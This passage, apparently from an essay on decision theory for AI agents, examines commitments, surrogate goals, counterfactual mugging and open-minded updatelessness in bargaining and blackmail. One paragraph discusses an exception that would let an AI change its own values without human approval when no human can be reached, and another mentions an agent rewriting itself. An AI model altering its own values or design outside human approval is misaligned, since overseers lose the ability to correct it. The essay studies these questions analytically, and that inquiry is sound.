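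This complicates the advice that a hybrid agent should wait and learn before it binds itself. Waiting makes sense for demands, because a good demand depends on who the counterparts are. The case for being willing to renegotiate, or for adopting a surrogate goal, depends much less on who they are. A hybrid could therefore make these commitments early and settle its demands later, provided that the added protection doesn't lead it to demand more.

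Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. The AI would then have to judge for itself whether a change qualifies, so a developer might prefer to install the surrogate goal before deployment, while people can still test it.

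## Situations the agent did not foresee

An agent can adopt a surrogate goal without knowing much about who will threaten it. A targeted commitment usually requires more knowledge, because the agent has to think of a kind of situation before it can commit to how it will act there. Counterfactual mugging is the standard test of what happens when the agent thinks of the situation too late.

As before, the predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives $10,000 to any agent that would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is therefore worth $4,950 on average.

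A hybrid agent that foresees the offer can bind itself. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent signs a contract that costs it $1,000 if the coin lands heads and it refuses to pay the $100. Any penalty above $100 would work. If the coin lands heads, the agent then pays, just as an updateless agent would. A hybrid agent that first hears of the offer after the coin has landed heads has signed no such contract, so it updates on the coin, sees that handing over $100 would bring it nothing, and refuses.

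### Whether the refusal is a loss

Refusing to pay is a loss if we judge by the agent's prospects before the coin toss. DiGiovanni judges instead by what the agent can still bring about, and once the coin has landed heads, paying does no good. On this view the hybrid agent made no mistake, because it could not have made a commitment about a case it had not conceived of, and it chose the better act once it faced that case.

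DiGiovanni is right about the agent facing the predictor. But an engineer who wrote the agent before the toss could have made it disposed to pay, and she may well regard its refusal as an oversight that lost $4,950. That figure is justified only if she knows which predictors the agent was going to meet.

One forum contributor made this point with a second predictor, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original mugger. Let *r* be the chance that the agent meets the second predictor instead of the mugger. A payer then expects $4,950 × (1 − *r*), and a refuser expects $10,000 × *r*, so refusing is better if *r* is above about 33%. Anyone who calls the refusal a loss is therefore assuming that predictors who reward payers are at least twice as common as predictors who reward refusers. That seems a fair guess, but there are no observations of either kind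 to support it.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that the agent should pay. In his version, the mugger tosses the coin once, then returns every week forever to ask for another $100 based on the same toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 every week. An updateless agent keeps paying, because each week's bargain looks equally good from its starting beliefs. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it has long known does not exist. Demski expects many readers who would happily pay in the first week to feel foolish by then, and even more foolish if the mugger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

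Demski also doubts that a realistic updateless agent would reliably pay even once. An agent has to learn which problem it is facing, so its starting beliefs must be broad enough to include many strange possibilities. He imagines starting beliefs that give a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent's best policy is to refuse muggers on Earth, and it refuses them even after learning that it lives on Earth. Decision theorists who report that updateless agents pay the mugger are assuming that the agent's starting beliefs include nothing like Lizard World.

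Demski sketches a compromise in which the agent judges policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and moves that time forward so that it eventually takes every fact into account. If the mugger tosses a new coin each week, such an agent can keep paying. If he keeps asking for money over the same old toss, it eventually stops. A hybrid could get much the same effect by promising to pay only over coins tossed in the past year. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this compromise.

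An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would leave its own design alone either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of that kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

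In another argument, Demski supposes that engineers want an AI to act on humanity's starting beliefs and have narrowed these down to two candidates. One is so wrong that even giving it equal weight would end in catastrophe. The engineers would surely want the AI to find out which candidate is right and drop the other, which is ordinary updating. Demski thinks humans are in a similar position, since they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse.

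### Wider commitments

If the hybrid puts the chance of ever meeting the mugger at one in a million, a commitment to pay is worth half a cent, which is less than the trouble of making it. A commitment that covers a thousand equally unlikely cases is worth about $5. Breadth spreads the cost of binding, and it also catches some cases that the agent hasn't thought of individually. The agent might promise to pay:

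- one particular predictor, on its next toss;
- any predictor with a proven record whose offer was worth accepting before the toss;
- anyone who tells a story of this kind;
- whatever it would have been good to have promised, in every situation.

A promise to pay anyone who tells the story is worthwhile if more than about one storyteller in fifty is genuine, since each genuine predictor is worth $4,950 on average and each impostor costs $100. But once the promise is public, it will attract impostors, because anyone can collect $100 by describing a coin. With a hundred impostors for each genuine predictor, the agent loses an average of $5,050 per genuine one. Requiring a proven record keeps the impostors out, but it also excludes a genuine predictor that has not yet built one up.

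The last promise on the list is the general commitment Schmied recommends, which also covers the visible bomb. If the agent also judged what "would have been good" from its starting beliefs, it would be no different from an updateless agent.

The agents between a hybrid and a fully updateless agent cannot all be ranked by how updateless they are. An agent that may learn three facts can commit to ignoring any combination of them when it acts, which gives eight possible commitments. If it ignores none, it is fully updateful, and if it ignores all three, it is fully updateless. But an agent that ignores only the result of a coin toss is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only a rival's demand.

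Real agents cannot list in advance every fact they may learn, so they have to commit to a general rule about which facts to ignore. A narrow rule, such as "ignore how a proven predictor's coin landed", is easy to apply, and the agent knows roughly what it has committed to. A rule such as "ignore whatever a wiser version of me would have ignored" covers far more cases, but the agent learns what the rule requires only as those cases come up. Others also have trouble predicting what the agent will do, which makes the commitment a weaker deterrent.

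### Possibilities missing from the starting beliefs

An updateless agent also has this problem, even though it never has to list situations. It chooses its policy by weighing the possibilities in its starting beliefs, so it gives no weight to a possibility it has never conceived of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which the opponent moves first but can predict the agent's whole policy before moving. An ordinary opponent predicts the policy and makes the best reply to it. Macé and colleagues call an opponent "crazy" if it dares regardless of the agent's policy, though such an opponent might only have unusual preferences or an earlier commitment of its own.

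With the payoffs already used for Chicken, let *q* be the chance that the opponent dares regardless. If the agent holds firm, meaning that it dares even after seeing its opponent dare, an ordinary opponent swerves and the agent gets 4, while the other kind crashes into it and it gets 0. Holding firm is therefore worth 4(1 − *q*). If the agent would give way, an ordinary opponent foresees this and dares, so the agent gets 1 from everybody. Holding firm is better when *q* is below three-quarters. (The limit is one in ten with the payoffs that Macé and colleagues use, because a crash there is ten times as bad as giving way.)

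Suppose the agent starts out unaware that an opponent might dare whatever the agent does. It expects every opponent to swerve if it holds firm, so it adopts a policy of holding firm. Then it sees its opponent dare, which it had not thought possible, and realizes that some opponents may dare regardless. Macé and colleagues describe three rules for what to do next.

A closed-minded agent ignores a discovery it did not foresee and carries out its plan. This approach is simple, but it sometimes doesn't specify what to do. For example, if the agent discovers that the game forbids its planned move, it has to do something else.

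An agent that is open-minded in the "ex ante optimal" sense asks what its starting beliefs should have been if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that looks best by those beliefs, among the policies consistent with what it has already done. Unlike an updating agent, it doesn't condition on having seen its opponent dare, so the possibility that it faces an ordinary opponent keeps whatever weight it should have had at the start. The agent keeps holding firm if it decides that *q* should have been 50%, and gives way if it decides on 90%.

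An agent that follows the "unexploitable" open-minded rule revises its policy in the same way, unless the revision would let an opponent profit from having made the agent aware of the unforeseen situation. In that case, the agent keeps its old policy.

The table shows what these rules earn when the revised *q* matches the real share of such opponents.

| Rule | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
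| Closed-minded | 2 | 0.4 |
| Open-minded, ex ante optimal | 2 | 1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 2 | 0.4 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than it would have under its earlier policy. At 90%, the ex ante optimal agent is exploitable in this sense. An ordinary opponent knows the agent will give way after a surprise, so the opponent dares, and the agent gets 1 instead of 4.

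No rule can be both optimal by the revised beliefs and safe from exploitation here, because the agent cannot tell an ordinary opponent that dares from one that would have dared anyway, and has to respond to both in the same way. Giving way is optimal by those beliefs, but only holding firm prevents an ordinary opponent from exploiting the agent. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept the exploitation. The figures support this choice, since at a 90% chance that the opponent would have dared anyway, giving way leaves the agent 3 worse off in one game out of ten and 1 better off in the other nine.

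They add that an open-minded agent might still choose to close its mind, either to save computation or because it expects further discoveries to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. It might also want to be easier to predict. An opponent can simulate a fixed policy more easily than one that changes with each new idea, so closing its mind can make the agent better at deterring opponents.

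Being unaware of the stubborn opponent hurts a hybrid just as much. If it has committed to daring, it crashes. Otherwise, it sees its opponent dare, updates, and gives way. This is its best move by its updated beliefs, but ordinary opponents could read in its code that it gives way and dare as well, so it gets 1 against everybody.

### Weighing a new possibility

The open-minded rules depend on what *q* should have been, and philosophers have not agreed on how to work that out. They have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* Pettigrew finds no satisfactory account of how to respond to possibilities one had never considered.

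The most popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires an agent that conceives of a new possibility to keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If it thought rain twice as likely as snow, it should still think so after it first conceives of hail. The proposal doesn't specify how likely hail is. In the game of Chicken, an agent could therefore give a newly conceived possibility a probability of 50% or 90% without breaking the rule, and its choice would determine whether it crashes. Some philosophers also reject the requirement to keep the old ratios, because conceiving of a new possibility can be evidence about the relative likelihood of the old ones.

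Another approach is to reserve some probability from the beginning for "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers regard such catch-all propositions as defective and conclude that standard Bayesian theory cannot handle awareness growth. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) rejects that argument and holds that the standard theory is especially well suited to handling awareness growth. A commenter on the open-minded proposal recommended something like a catch-all to make an agent more cautious about committing. The reply was that caution beforehand is sensible but doesn't tell the agent what to do once it has thought of the stubborn opponent.

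An agent can guard against some surprises without identifying them in advance. A forecaster estimating how likely a government is to fall may look up how often similar governments have fallen. That rate includes some brought down by earthquakes, so her estimate covers that risk even if she never thought of it. Likewise, a hybrid deciding whether to refuse blackmail can use what has happened to similar agents to estimate the chance of an attack on an agent bound to refuse, whatever the attackers' reasons.

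*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes a principle, proposed by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, that an agent's present probability for something should equal the probability it expects to have after its awareness grows. An agent that expects further thought to raise *q* above three-quarters should act now as though *q* were already that high. The principle doesn't help an agent that has no idea what it is missing.

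*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows its picture is incomplete. The agent cannot say what would surprise it, but it assigns a probability of surprise to each action and a value to learning something it could not have foreseen. A hybrid could use a similar term when it calculates the cost of a commitment. In the blackmail example, binding was worth $8.5 million a year before setup costs. If an unforeseen event would add $500 million to that cost, the commitment would still be worth making as long as the chance of such an event was below 1.7% a year.

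### Exit clauses

An agent that can't foresee everything will want its promises to include an escape clause for surprises. It can't list those surprises in advance, so the clause has to describe the kinds that would release it from the promise.

Opponents may deliberately create situations the agent did not foresee. Kokotajlo, in a comment on *Open-minded updatelessness*, imagines a blackmailer who sees that his target revises its policy whenever it becomes aware of something new. He makes a threat that the target had not conceived of. The target then decides that its policy should have been to give in all along, so it gives in. Once agents expect this of each other, they have a reason to adopt outlandish strategies before their rivals do, and the commitment race starts again.

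Defenders of the open-minded rule answered that it rewards opponents only for telling the agent things it would have wanted to know at the outset. An agent that had known about stubborn opponents from the start, and had thought them common enough, would have chosen to give way, and ordinary opponents would have taken advantage of that too. This is a good answer if the agent can settle on *q* independently of how its opponents behave. It is weaker if ordinary opponents can raise the agent's estimate by imitating stubborn ones, because the estimate is supposed to count only opponents who really are stubborn. Another commenter thought that any power to revoke a commitment gives up value in the usual game of Chicken, where the opponent is known to be rational. Macé and colleagues would reply that the agent in their game doesn't know whether its opponent is rational.

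Some exceptions to a commitment are safe. If the promised action turns out to be impossible, the agent may as well do the nearest thing it can. This exception doesn't help a blackmailer, because one who could make refusal impossible would not need it.

Other exits require a test of who gains from the surprise. In Chicken, an ordinary opponent gets 1 if it swerves before a firm agent and 4 if the agent gives way, so it would accept a loss of up to 3 to trigger the exit. It loses nothing by daring if the agent then yields, so daring should not release the agent from its commitment. A verified history of crashes is better evidence, because an ordinary opponent loses 1 each time it crashes instead of swerving. With four crashes it would lose 4 to gain 3 from one agent. But if it expects to meet ten agents with the same exit clause, it stands to gain 30, so the agents would have to insist on more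 than thirty crashes, and few opponents that really do dare regardless would survive that many.

The agent can also let a surprise change its commitments for future encounters but not for the current one. It will then crash with the first opponent of a new kind, but no opponent can improve its own result by surprising the agent. Several opponents working together could still manipulate what the agent does in later encounters.

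A random exit also works, within limits. When the agent sees its opponent dare, it gives way slightly less than a quarter of the time and otherwise holds firm. If the opponent knows these odds but cannot predict the outcome, daring earns an ordinary opponent just under 4 × ¼ = 1, so it swerves. The agent gets 4 from ordinary opponents and about 0.25 from stubborn ones, for an average of 4 − 3.75*q*. That is better than always holding firm, whatever *q* is, and better than always giving way if *q* is below 80%. This resembles Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. With a random exit, optimality and unexploitability conflict only when *q* is above 80%, rather than 75%.

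This suggests that a hybrid agent should have different exits for different commitments. A refusal to pay blackmailers should have only the safe exits and the delayed ones, because a blackmailer chooses what the agent sees. A promise to cooperate can be easier to exit, since the partner has less to gain by surprising the agent into breaking it.

### Updating on one's own computations

Some surprises come from the agent's own reasoning. A predictor could base the mugging on the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin flip, with an even digit counting as heads and an odd digit as tails. Working out the digit would then affect an updateful agent in the same way as seeing the coin.

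Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, so an agent ordinarily has no reason to turn it down. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* points out that the theorem assumes the agent's acts have no bearing on the state of the world it is uncertain about. A predictor breaks that assumption, whether the evidence comes from a coin or a calculation. In an older forum discussion of a mugging over a digit of pi, two contributors argued themselves into and out of paying, and both eventually admitted that they no longer knew how to make such decisions.

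A commenter on Soto's essay about the limits of updatelessness proposed that an agent should update on whatever it computes but stay updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races would at least end reasonably, and it would still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems common in the real world. It would lose some counterfactual muggings based on digits of pi. The commenter thought these were rare and suggested that the agent could precommit to handling them, for instance by building another agent to do so.

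This is the hybrid's method applied only to computations, so Soto's objections also apply to the hybrid. He questioned whether anyone can cleanly separate computation from observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, but allowed that this may not matter in practice. He was more worried that other agents would not give up the advantages of committing before they think, especially if they start from very different beliefs. He also replied that an agent has to choose its precommitments before it has thought about much, so it may choose bad ones.

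The commenter conceded that the proposal was not a complete solution and accepted losing some value, much as an evidential decision theorist might rely on outside commitments in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems. That seems reasonable where the gaps are few. Soto's reply is strongest against sweeping precommitments. An agent can easily see that it should pay a mugger who will use a digit it hasn't yet computed, but to decide how to treat every digit, theorem and inference about its rivals, it would already need to have done much of the thinking.

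Soto describes two kinds of foresight that would help an agent, though agents seldom have either. If an agent knew that the digit would be useful only when a quiz host asked for it, the agent could promise to compute the digit for the quiz and then forget it, and so lose nothing in a mugging. If it knew that the only mugging would be over that digit, it could promise to pay and then use the digit freely everywhere else.

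### How varied and how recognisable the situations are

The hybrid's losses depend on how many kinds of situation call for binding commitments and how well the agent can tell them apart from situations that only look similar.

Developers could use a log of the agent's dealings with parties that forecast its behaviour to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. A standard estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If 30 kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate is 3%. At that rate, if each omission costs as much as an unforeseen mugging, the hybrid loses an average of about $149 per encounter compared with an agent that gets every new case right. The loss shrinks if the kinds repeat, because the hybrid can commit to a policy for each kind after first meeting it. The estimate will be too low if opponents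 seek out situations that the hybrid's commitments don't cover.

Developers could measure how well the agent recognizes genuine cases by mixing them with imitations and counting its mistakes. The accuracy it needs depends on the stakes. A promise to pay muggers can remain worthwhile with far more mistakes than a promise to hold firm in Chicken.

If the situations are varied but easy to recognise, wider commitments have few drawbacks and the hybrid should make them. If the situations are few, a short list of commitments is enough. If they are varied and hard to recognise, a wide commitment will often apply in the wrong situations. An updateless policy has the same problem, because it too must prescribe the same response to situations that look the same.

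More capable agents may not find this easier, since their counterparts will be more capable too. But Soto allows that some areas of thought may be safe for agents to explore before they commit, and that a superintelligence might notice this in time.
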